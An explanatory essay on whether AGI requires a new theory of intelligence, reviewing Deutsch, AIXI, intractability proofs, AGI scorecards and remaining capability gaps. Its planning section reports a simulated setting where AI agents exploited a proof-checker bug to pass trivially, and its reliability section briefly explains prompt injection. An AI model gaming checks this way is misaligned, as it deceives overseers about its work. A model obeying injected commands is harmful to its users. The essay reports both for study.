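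Deutsch's own account of human origins makes this hard to accept. He argues that our ancestors' brains evolved because it was useful to copy their elders' complex behaviour, and that for hundreds of thousands of years innovation was too rare for its benefits to have exerted much, if any, evolutionary pressure. If so, selection for faithful copying produced minds capable of physics, and training a network to imitate human text might likewise produce more than imitation. Deutsch can reply that nobody can copy an unfamiliar skill without guessing what each step is for, so selection favoured real understanding from the start, whereas a network may predict text by simpler means. That's a fair reply, but it makes the dispute an empirical one about what networks learn, which the lack of a theory doesn't settle.

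He also considers evolving an AGI from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objects that the experiment would cause vast suffering and might end in a static culture, but he doesn't claim that it couldn't work.

It is unclear how much of Deutsch's kind of creativity is needed for AGI in the economic sense used here. Plenty of paid work has a checkable result, but a good deal of research doesn't. Mathematics is hard to classify. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted, computer-checkable proof of a conjecture about quantum speed-ups. If it holds up, the finished proof can't have been in the training data, because the conjecture was open. But a proof either passes the check or fails it, so Deutsch could class it with chess.

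Behaviour alone couldn't change Deutsch's mind. According to *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, an essay on his 2011 book, he thinks an observer can't tell how much of the knowledge in a program's output came from the input and how much the program created. He may be right, but a claim that no behaviour could count against does little to help forecast what machines will be able to do.

His essay is also no comfort to people who hear "missing theory" and think "far away". Humans can create explanations and apes can't, Deutsch reasons, so the information for how to do it must be contained in the small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concluded that perhaps a single idea is missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". (This has the same weakness as Kurzweil's genome argument. A small difference isn't necessarily an easy one to discover.)

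### The claim that AGI is theory-limited

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) presented a more technical version of the argument in October 2025. It builds on Deutsch and Popper to argue that a lack of theory, not of data or scale, holds AGI back. Two of its arguments are specific enough to check.

One concerns what training can change. Fix a model's architecture *A*, its vocabulary *V* and the maximum length *L* of text it can take in. The models that training could ever produce then form a fixed family,

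*H*(*A*, *V*, *L*) = { *p*_θ : θ is any setting of the adjustable numbers },

where *p*_θ is the model's rule for predicting the next token. Training moves θ around inside the family but never enlarges it. If some error can't be corrected by any member of the family, more training won't correct it either. Only an engineer can, by changing the architecture.

This is true, but it would matter only if the family left out something that AGI needs, and Thomas doesn't show that it does. The pocket calculator that Thomas uses as a comparison also has a fixed family, but a tiny one. A large network that can write out intermediate steps and read them back has an enormous family, which may well include programs that make conjectures and criticise them. Human brains also have a roughly fixed anatomy, and people still invent new theories.

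The other argument is about cause and effect. Suppose *X* and *Y* tend to occur together. *X* might cause *Y*, *Y* might cause *X*, or a third factor might cause both. All three can produce the same observations, but changing *X* would change *Y* only in the first case. So in general, no amount of passive observation can show what an intervention would do. Thomas takes this result from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it is a theorem, so a bigger network can't get around it.

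But language models learn from more than passive observation of the world. Their training text is full of reports of experiments, in which people deliberately changed things. Models trained by reinforcement learning also take actions, such as running a program, and learn from the results. It's an open question whether they learn enough about causes in these ways, but Pearl's theorem doesn't rule it out.

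Thomas's definitions also make the thesis different from the one at issue here. Thomas defines an AGI as a system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without limit, and *competence* as the ability to use such knowledge to solve problems. Thomas grants that many present systems have a lot of competence. A very competent system could do most cognitive work and still not be an AGI in this sense. Natural selection has no intelligence by these definitions, because the knowledge it creates isn't explanatory. Yet it produced people, so a process with no understanding of intelligence can evidently give rise to it.

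### What builders have managed without a theory

Human evolution is the clearest counterexample to the premise that general intelligence requires a designer who understands it. Theory therefore isn't necessary in principle, though doing without it may take an absurd amount of computation, as Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP for the evolution anchor suggests. Human evolution is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any creatures intelligent enough to ask the question would observe that evolution had produced them, even if this happened on only one planet in a trillion. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this selection effect in 2012. One partial answer is that crows and octopuses separately evolved fairly sophisticated cognition, which wasn't necessary for human observers to exist.

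The steam engine is the standard example from technology. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine by 1712. Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first theory of how much work heat can do until 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. In between, John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design by varying one part at a time and measuring the results.

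The early steam engine builders knew that the atmosphere has weight and that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum. They also knew exactly what they wanted the engine to do and could measure it by the amount of water raised per bushel of coal, but they lacked an account of how the engine worked. AGI developers are in a similar position if AGI means a system that does most cognitive work, since employers can at least judge the work. If Deutsch is right that AGI has no testable function, developers have no equivalent measure, and the comparison fails.

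AI's own history offers more relevant evidence. In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while but then held them back, and general methods that could use more compute, mainly search and learning, overtook their programs by a wide margin. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so developers should build only methods that let a machine discover them.

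Deutsch draws nearly the opposite conclusion from chess. He writes that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from focusing the program more narrowly on promising moves. Genewein and colleagues lend this some support, pointing out that simply giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

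DeepMind's AlphaZero partly reconciles the two views. In 2017 it beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Its search was extremely selective, as Deutsch would expect. It learned which positions to examine by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, as Sutton would expect, but it couldn't decide to play something other than chess.

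People who think AGI must wait for a theory of intelligence can reasonably reply that trial and error finds whatever passes the experimenter's test. Any test covers a finite set of tasks, but a general system must also handle tasks that nobody has tested, so passing gives no assurance that a system is general. Chess, Go and image recognition are narrow problems, and a system could master any number of such problems without being generally intelligent.

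As the reply shows, a builder without a theory has no guarantee of success, but the builder may still have evidence. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet it could also translate, do simple arithmetic and write short programs without separate training for those tasks. That is some reason to expect more such skills, even if scaling laws can't be used to predict which will come next. The lack of a theory makes it much harder to be confident about when or whether present methods will reach AGI, but it's a poor reason to think they can't.

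The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* takes the harder line, comparing the hope that scaling will produce a mind with the old belief that meat produces maggots. The comparison weakens the case for scaling less than it seems to, because although maggots don't come from meat, life did once come from non-living matter without anyone designing it.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

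Sutton doesn't read *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for larger language models, though people often cite it as one. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to imitate what people would say, not to predict what will happen in the world. In his view, they have no real goal, so they can't learn from experience whether an action was right. He expected systems that learn directly from experience to overtake them. Language models would then become another instance of his lesson, because they depend so heavily on knowledge people have already written down.

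Sutton's view counts against the assumption that present language models need only more compute, but it gives much less support to the argument that AGI must wait for a theory of intelligence. He already has a general approach in mind, reinforcement learning from continual experience, and he doesn't think it has to wait for a theory of the human mind. He said that researchers lack good automated methods for getting a network to generalise well, which is the sort of specific gap that would support the claim that AGI needs new concepts. His view also leaves room for a mixed outcome, since developers now add reinforcement learning to language models on a large scale. Sutton doubted that a model trained on imitation is a good place to start, but developers are testing that prediction.

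### The theory that exists

General intelligence has had a formal theory since around 2000, so it isn't quite true that nobody can state what it is. Marcus Hutter created the theory by combining decision theory with a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff had published in 1964.

Solomonoff's method, now called *Solomonoff induction*, predicts how a sequence will continue by considering every computer program that could have produced it. A program of *n* bits gets a starting weight of 2^−*n*, so each extra bit halves the weight, which favors simpler explanations. The method discards programs that conflict with the data and averages the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. After 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, a very short program predicts 0, and it outweighs the longer programs that predict something else. If a program of *K* bits generates the data, the method's squared prediction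 errors add up to at most about 0.35 × *K*, however long the sequence runs.

Hutter's agent, AIXI, uses these weighted programs as its model of the world. It works out how each possible course of action would turn out under every program, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−*K*(μ) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

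Here π is the agent, *V*(π, μ) is the reward it can expect in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, but the score is a weighted average across environments, so other agents can do better in some of them.

No computer can run AIXI. To decide which programs fit the data, it would have to know which ones eventually produce an output and which run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can decide that. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. It needs roughly *t* × 2^*l* steps for every action. For programs of just 1,000 bits, 2^*l* is about 10^301, compared with 10^41 FLOP for the evolution anchor. More practical approximations exist, and one from 2011 learned to play a simplified Pac-Man, but that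 is far short of what a useful worker can do.

The theory does help a builder by dividing the problem into prediction and planning, and by proving that an ideal solution exists for a very broad class of tasks. Genewein, Hutter, Legg and colleagues argue that training a large network to predict text is a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method which improves with scale, and that much of AIXI's work could be moved into the predictor. On this view, adding search and planning to a language model roughly follows AIXI's recipe. They call their argument neither complete nor conclusive, and they concede that theory of this kind hasn't been the main driver of modern AI. They compare such theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately yield a design for a modern combustion engine.

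The theory itself has gaps. AIXI can't represent itself as part of the world, because it models only computable environments and is not itself computable. An extension published in 2025 is meant to fix this. Averaging over all computable worlds may also be the wrong standard for a machine that has to work in the actual world.

Deutsch's deeper objection is that updating probabilities can only choose among existing guesses or fine-tune them, never come up with a new one. Solomonoff induction never needs a new guess, because it starts with every computable hypothesis. A real machine can consider only a tiny fraction of these, so it has to find promising ones without checking them all, and AIXI contains no account of how to do that. The existing theory describes what an ideal general intelligence would achieve, which is enough to refute the claim that nobody can state *what* AGI would do. But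 it leaves open how a finite machine could come close to that ideal, so it offers little help in building one.

### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove mathematically a much stronger conclusion, that no practical method can create human-like AI by learning from data.

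The proof imagines an engineer under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time for, each pairing a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, and she can use any learning method. Her task is to find a program of limited length that behaves in a human-like way a little more often than a random guesser would. In simplified notation, the program *A* has to satisfy

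Pr[ *A*(*s*) is in *B*(*s*) ] ≥ |*B*(*s*)| ÷ |*B*| + ε.

*B*(*s*) is the set of human-like behaviours in situation *s*, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and ε is a small margin above chance.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved to be extremely hard. Hirahara's problem is to tell whether a short program can predict some data perfectly or no program of roughly that size can do much better than chance. A fast solution to it would give a fast solution to every problem in the class called NP, which includes thousands of scheduling and routing problems for which no one has found a fast solution despite decades of work. Assuming that no such solution exists, even using random choices, learning human-like behaviour is *intractable*, meaning that the computation required grows faster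 than any fixed power of the size of the situations and soon exceeds any conceivable supply.

Nearly all computer scientists accept the assumption about NP. But, as Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argued later in 2024, the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is impossible to learn. It covers a method that has to succeed on *any* pattern of situations and behaviours, including patterns constructed to be as hard as possible, whereas human behaviour is one particular pattern with a great deal of structure.

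Machine learning problems are often much harder in the worst case than in the typical case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that training a neural network with only three units is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, if the method has to work for every possible set of examples. Engineers now routinely train networks with millions of units, because real data isn't chosen to defeat them. Language models also pass a version of the theorem's test by predicting, far better than chance, how a passage of human writing continues. They couldn't do this if human text were among the worst cases. Text is only one kind of behaviour, and predicting it somewhat well falls far short of AGI. But the theorem's standard is just as low, so it can't explain why machines would succeed at text and fail at other kinds of behaviour.

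Guerzhoy identified two obstacles to repairing the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like" to show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. They would also need to account for the built-in tendencies of each learning method, since a method that fails on patterns in general may be well suited to those people produce.

The need for a definition is a problem for sceptics, because their own argument begins with the claim that nobody has one. Deutsch rejects the idea that language models are close to AGI, but he says in Naval's interview *Deutsch Files III* that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. That rules out a proof that machine learning will never produce AGI as well as a proof that it will.

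## Checking each missing capability against the methods now known

If AGI doesn't require a theory of intelligence, the claim that it needs ideas no road map contains depends on particular abilities. The claim holds if today's systems lack an ability that AGI requires and nobody can name a credible way to supply it. Checking this takes a list of the abilities AGI needs, and critics and enthusiasts tend to list different ones.

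### Ten domains and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by comparing an AI system with a well-educated adult on a list of capabilities. Its 33 authors come from both camps and include Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The list's ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of test results and which most modern intelligence tests follow. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and the table breaks down the totals for two OpenAI models.

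| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacks, 23 are for sight, hearing, speed, and holding images or sounds in mind. Ten are for storing new memories, four for avoiding made-up answers, and three for working out a rule from examples or feedback.

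In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) estimated whether each gap needs ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models of 2024, or a "paradigm shift" like the pretrained transformer. They thought long-term memory storage needs a standard breakthrough and ordinary engineering would probably close every other gap. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

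The total score is a poor guide to how far AI still is from general intelligence, because it depends on choices that psychology doesn't settle. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally and leave out six physical and sensory abilities that the theory includes. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a system that reasoned flawlessly but had no body would score 50 percent.

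Averaging also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

*M*(*p*) = [ (*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n* ]^(1/*p*),

where each *s* is the score in one domain. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values punish weak domains more. Fourati takes the mean over all *p* from −1 to 1, which cuts GPT-5 to 24 percent and GPT-4 to 7.

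A weakness of those figures is that they depend on how zeros are handled. A single zero would reduce every average with *p* at or below 0 to zero, so Fourati substitutes a floor of 10^-6. With that floor, GPT-5's geometric mean (the case *p* = 0) is 16 percent, while a floor of 1 percent would make it about 39 percent. The method does show how much depends on one domain, since raising memory storage from 0 to 30 percent adds 3 points to the ordinary average but lifts the geometric mean to about 54 percent.

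*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the scorer can choose the conditions for testing memory. ChatGPT can save facts about a user between conversations, and a tester who allowed that feature might not give GPT-5 a zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. As late as November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on their original scores. The profile is a year out of date, so the 57 percent figure is not a measure of current models.

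### Six capabilities and their grades

Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer the score as a direct predictor of automation, which the economic definition of AGI is about. Some abilities that matter a great deal at work also carry little weight in the score. Planning, for example, is worth a single point, which GPT-5 earned on tasks such as arranging a two-week trip through three cities.

The list below therefore regroups the gaps by what critics say is missing. The grade applies to the missing part, because some version of every capability already works.

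| Capability | What works now | What is missing | Grade of the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning and long-term memory | Notes, search and long prompts | Lasting new skills without the loss of old ones | Known but unproven |
| Learning from few examples | Picking up a task from examples in a prompt | Learning an unfamiliar occupation from as little practice as a person needs | Not known |
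| Models of the physical world and of causes | Short simulations and simple robot movements | Dependable predictions in unfamiliar situations | Known but unproven |
| Planning over long tasks | Large software projects | Projects whose success takes weeks to judge | Known but unproven |
| Forming new concepts | New results from existing concepts | New concepts from raw observation | Not known |
| Reliability | Automatic checks, where they exist | Recognising errors where no check exists | Known but unproven |

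### Continual learning and long-term memory

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters when training ends. The model can use whatever is in its *context window*, the text it can take in at once, but it keeps nothing after the session closes. People expect a human assistant corrected in March not to repeat the mistake in June, but a frozen model will repeat it unless someone adds the correction to its context window again.

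The usual remedies work around the problem. A longer context window holds more of the history, and a search tool can fetch old notes from a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such work-arounds "capability contortions". They point out that long contexts take a lot of computing power, can overload the model's attention, and don't scale to weeks of accumulated experience. A database of notes also stores facts better than skills, just as only reading notes on a violin lesson would not improve someone's playing much.

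The direct remedy is to keep changing the parameters. Done naively, this causes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material overwrites the numbers that old skills depended on. One family of methods protects the important numbers. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, minimises

new error + (λ ÷ 2) × Σ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²,

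where θᵢ\* is the value of a parameter after the old task, *F*ᵢ measures how much the old task relied on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Unimportant parameters stay free to learn something new.

Another family of methods adds a small component and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a continually updated LoRA adapter, which represents the change to a large table of parameters as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers, an adapter of width 8 reduces the count of numbers to train from 100 million to 160,000.

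Small size doesn't prevent forgetting, however. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, taught new facts to a small language model and then retested it on older questions. Its score fell by 89 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71 percent with a LoRA adapter. It fell by only 11 percent when they gave the model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the few slots most specific to the new facts. That is among the best published results on forgetting, but the experiment tested facts taught to a small model and didn't test months of learning on the job.

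Researchers can therefore name several methods and have shown them working below the level required, which meets the standard for the middle grade. People still draw opposite conclusions from the same score of zero. Khoja and Hiscott expect one breakthrough to be enough. *Continual Learning*, an essay on the same definition, treats the gap as a reason nobody can predict AGI's arrival.

Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, doubts that the lack of continual learning is a barrier. Khoja and Hiscott quote him suggesting in August 2025 that developers might train models to learn better within a context, or even update the parameters while a model reads. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel he went further, saying that AGI may not need continual learning as a separate ability, because broad training could cover most of what an employee learns at work. This is plausible for a profession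 with good textbooks, but less so for knowledge that exists only inside one company, unless the company can write it down.

### Learning from few examples

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer passed a driving test in Florida after 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the real miles alone would take nearly 7 million hours.

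The comparison exaggerates the gap. Waymo's total is the full distance its cars have driven, not the minimum they needed in order to learn, and the company wants them to be much safer than a new driver. The teenager had also spent 16 years watching how objects and people move. Even so, the gap is too large for any plausible correction to remove.

Language models look much better when the prompt includes examples. In 2020, GPT-3 could already learn a simple task from a few worked examples, without any change to its parameters. This *in-context learning* is in everyday use. Another method, test-time training, briefly trains a temporary copy of the model on the examples and on altered versions of them, such as rotated pictures. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues reported in 2024 that this made a model up to six times as accurate on visual puzzles as an ordinary fine-tuned model.

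It's unclear how widely such results apply, because learning from few examples may not be a single skill. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* lists learning to drive, guessing the rule behind a puzzle, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a hard mathematical problem, and asks whether these are all the same skill. A method that solves puzzles may not help a system settle into a new job. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes a similar point with DeepMind's MuZero, a program that learned 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th without training on it.

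In-context learning works best when the new task resembles something in the training data. No known method offers reasonable confidence that a machine could learn a truly unfamiliar occupation with as little practice as a person needs, so this part is graded "not known". That grade supports the concept claim only if AGI requires the ability. Machines can work around the lack of it in a way people can't, because one copy's experience can train every other copy. A million hours of practice in accounting is worthwhile if the resulting system can do the work of a million accountants. The workaround fails where there isn't enough experience to train on, as in a new field of research or a job that only a few people do.

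### Models of the physical world and of causes

A *world model* predicts how a situation will develop, including how the system's own actions would affect it. Khoja and Hiscott report how language models did on three tests of this ability in 2025. On SPACE, a set of spatial puzzles from Apple, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 43.8 percent in 2024 to 70.8 percent in 2025, compared with 88.9 percent for people. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are as the viewpoint moves, their scores rose from 38.8 to 59.7 percent, still below the human average. But on IntPhys 2, in which a model judges whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than guessing.

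The first two results suggest that ordinary development is working, but the IntPhys 2 result does not. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to raise scores on it anyway. This was a guess, but a reasonable one, because scores on many other tests have risen with general progress.

Genewein and colleagues warn of a subtler failure in reasoning about causes. A system that learns to act from records of other people's actions may fall into "self-delusions". For example, a model might be trained on doctors' notes that record prescriptions but omit the test results behind them. In these notes, an antibiotic prescription is good evidence of an infection, because the doctor had seen the test. If the model then prescribes an antibiotic without seeing a test, it may treat its own prescription as evidence of an infection. The remedy is to let the system act and learn from the consequences, as reinforcement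 learning does.

Some systems already learn a world model and practise inside it. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. It did much of its practice in sequences generated by its world model. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates scenes that a user can walk around in, but they stay consistent for only a few minutes.

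### LeCun's alternative to predicting words and pixels

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such models should not try to predict everything. A system that generates the next frame of a video has to produce every leaf on every tree, although nobody can predict how the leaves will move and their exact movement rarely matters. His *Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, or JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of the next frame instead.

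It has two main parts. An encoder *E* turns an image or a piece of video into a list of numbers that describes it. A predictor *P* takes the description of what the system can see, *x*, and estimates the description of what it can't see, *y*, such as a hidden region or a later moment. Training reduces the distance

| *P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*′(*y*) |.

Since the comparison is between descriptions, the encoder can drop details that are impossible to predict. It could also give every scene the same description, which would make the distance zero without the encoder learning anything. To prevent this, *E*′ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder that training doesn't adjust directly.

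Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned in this way from more than a million hours of video. The researchers then added a predictor that also takes a robot arm's movements into account, and trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, the system receives and encodes a picture of the goal. It tries out many possible sequences of movements in the predictor, keeps those that should end closest to the goal, and refines them. It then carries out the first movement, looks again and repeats the process.

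Meta reported that robots using V-JEPA 2 successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65 to 80 percent of the time in laboratories new to the system. This result also bears on learning from few examples, because the system trained on 62 hours of robot video, which is close to the practice time a learner driver gets. However, it had first trained on a million hours of other video. A 16-year-old awake for 16 hours a day has seen about 93,000 hours, so V-JEPA 2 had more than ten times as much to watch and learned a much simpler skill. People also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps for longer movements.

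LeCun's full design requires the system to find those steps itself. Its planner would work at several levels, using coarse long-term predictions to set goals for finer short-term ones. According to Transformer, a version of this might eventually break down an aim such as entering a new market into steps, and those into smaller steps. AMI Labs, the company LeCun started after leaving Meta, hopes to build such a system, but no published system plans this way outside narrow settings.

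JEPA is a clear case of "known but unproven". LeCun has argued for decades that something like it is necessary, and said before leaving Meta in 2025 that scaling language models would not produce human-level AI. V-JEPA 2 is evidence that his method works, but not that scaling language models will fail. Language models also build abstract internal representations when predicting a word, and may reach AGI before any alternative is ready. The economic definition of AGI excludes robotics, so weak physical intuition would matter in engineering or surgery planning but hardly at all in tax law.

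### Planning over long tasks

LeCun also argues against language models on the grounds that their errors compound. If each step of a task has a 99 percent chance of being right and any mistake is fatal, a task of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and that probability falls quickly toward zero as tasks get longer.

The arithmetic is correct, but a system can recover from most mistakes if it notices them. If it catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1 percent a step, and the same task succeeds about 90 percent of the time. Much of the recent progress on long tasks comes from this kind of checking. Developers reward models for completing whole tasks, which encourages the models to test their work and return to an earlier step when something fails. Software around the model also divides a job into parts, keeps a written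 plan and summarises earlier work before the context window fills.

The best results that Genewein and colleagues cite include the translation of a 500,000-line program and a system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs. They still say that current models struggle with robust decision-making in interactive environments.

Software has an unusual advantage here because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Many jobs give no such signal for months. A developer could in principle train a model on business strategy by letting it run companies, but each attempt would take a year and yield a single, noisy result. This is an example of a long "effective horizon length", in Cotra's term. Simulated companies would be faster, but the model would also learn the simulator's mistakes.

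Even a good automatic check can mislead. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let the agent rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, although some agents denounced it and organised a boycott.

Planning methods are thus in use for long tasks with dependable tests. For other long tasks, of which there are many, methods are known but unproven, and the obstacle is mostly a shortage of feedback.

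### Forming new concepts and the abstraction barrier

The case for an unknown ingredient is stronger for inventing concepts. Today's models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force, gene and inflation, and they are very good at combining these. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, hypothesizes that they can't produce new basic concepts, a limit he calls the *abstraction barrier*. His reasoning is that computation alone only rearranges symbols, and only a being with experience of the world can connect the symbols to reality in the first place.

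Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, all of it limited to scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no educated adult in 1600 could have done it either. It took many people about three centuries, with new instruments and new observations. A fairer experiment would let millions of copies of the model run experiments and publish their findings to one another for a long time. Nobody knows how that would turn out. Genewein and colleagues themselves present the barrier as a hypothesis about the step from AGI to *super*intelligence, and say it might hold a single system at about the level of AGI, in which case it wouldn't prevent AGI.

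Other researchers report the same weakness without relying on Lerchner's philosophy. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) distinguishes concepts that compress familiar patterns from those that make new thoughts possible, and cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's argument that AI still falls short of human abstraction. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on abstract visual puzzles, concludes that systems succeed through search, stored libraries and pattern matching, and that none spontaneously discovers a transferable principle from a few examples. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examines 160 attempts at unfamiliar interactive games, both models scored below 1 percent. Within months, a newer model passed 60 percent on the same games. Such fast improvement probably didn't need a wholly new idea, though a better score doesn't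 prove that the model forms concepts as people do.

A machine can form a useful concept that it didn't get from people. AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, and Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted concepts from it that don't appear in human play. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. But AlphaZero had a complete set of rules and a clear way to tell who won, while a scientist has neither and must decide what to measure before there is any data.

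"Not known" fits concept formation better than the middle grade, because nobody has shown a credible way to extend AlphaZero's self-play to a world without explicit rules, though a generous grader might still count AlphaZero as enough for the middle grade. As with learning from few examples, it is harder to say whether AGI needs the ability. Most paid cognitive work applies existing concepts, and few accountants or lawyers ever invent new ones. The gap would be much more serious if the definition of AGI required matching the best scientists.

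### Reliability

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in 2023 that reliability might be the hardest challenge for neural networks, according to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*. An assistant that is right 95 percent of the time saves little work if a person has to check everything to find the 5 percent that is wrong.

The best-studied failure is *hallucination*, in which a model makes something up and presents it as fact. OpenAI's SimpleQA test consists of obscure factual questions that the model must answer without looking anything up. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 percent of them, while Anthropic's models did so far less often. The problem persisted in GPT-5.5, which led many tests in 2026 but was more likely than its competitors to state a wrong answer with confidence.

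Part of the cause is how developers score models' answers. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, a model always does better to guess. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025 to deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above *t*. If *t* is 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is only 60 percent sure does better to say it doesn't know.

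OpenAI published a comparison that suggests how much this can help. Its o4-mini model almost never declined a SimpleQA question and got 75 percent of them wrong. A newer small model declined 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong, while answering nearly as many correctly (22 percent, compared with 24 percent for o4-mini). Users could trust the newer model's answers more, even though it knew no more facts.

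Genewein and colleagues list hallucination among the problems that might need a major change of method, because training text isn't labelled with how certain each statement is. They also list *prompt injection*, in which a model can obey a command hidden in a web page because it reads instructions and data in the same stream of text. They note that both problems have become less severe in newer models, but that no one knows whether this will continue.

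Methods for making AI reliable are in use wherever a computer can check the answer. Elsewhere, they are known but unproven. How reliable AGI must be depends on the job. A model that drafts advertisements can be wrong far more often than one that approves loans. Employers manage human workers' mistakes with reviews and second opinions, and these checks can also catch a machine's errors if the reviewer doesn't make the same ones.

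### An advance of a known kind, or an idea nobody can name

People who say that AGI "needs breakthroughs" often mean something much weaker than that it needs ideas no road map contains. Genewein and colleagues distinguish *evolutions* of the present method, such as longer memory, continual learning and better training for agents, from *paradigm shifts*, which are new architectures or ways of training that nobody can predict. Large groups of researchers are already working on the evolutions. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current recipe is insufficient for AGI, and they say that some evolutions will be necessary. They don't say that a paradigm shift will be, although they can't rule it out.

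Amodei, at one end of the range, expects supposed barriers to disappear as developers train on more tasks with more compute. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, also thinks present methods are enough. Both run companies whose value depends on that being true, which is a reason for caution, but they also see results before outsiders do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave about even odds in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that scaling existing methods would be enough to reach AGI. Yet Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* quotes him in early 2026 as saying that AGI could arrive in five years. Researchers can already name the gaps he mentions, such as memory.

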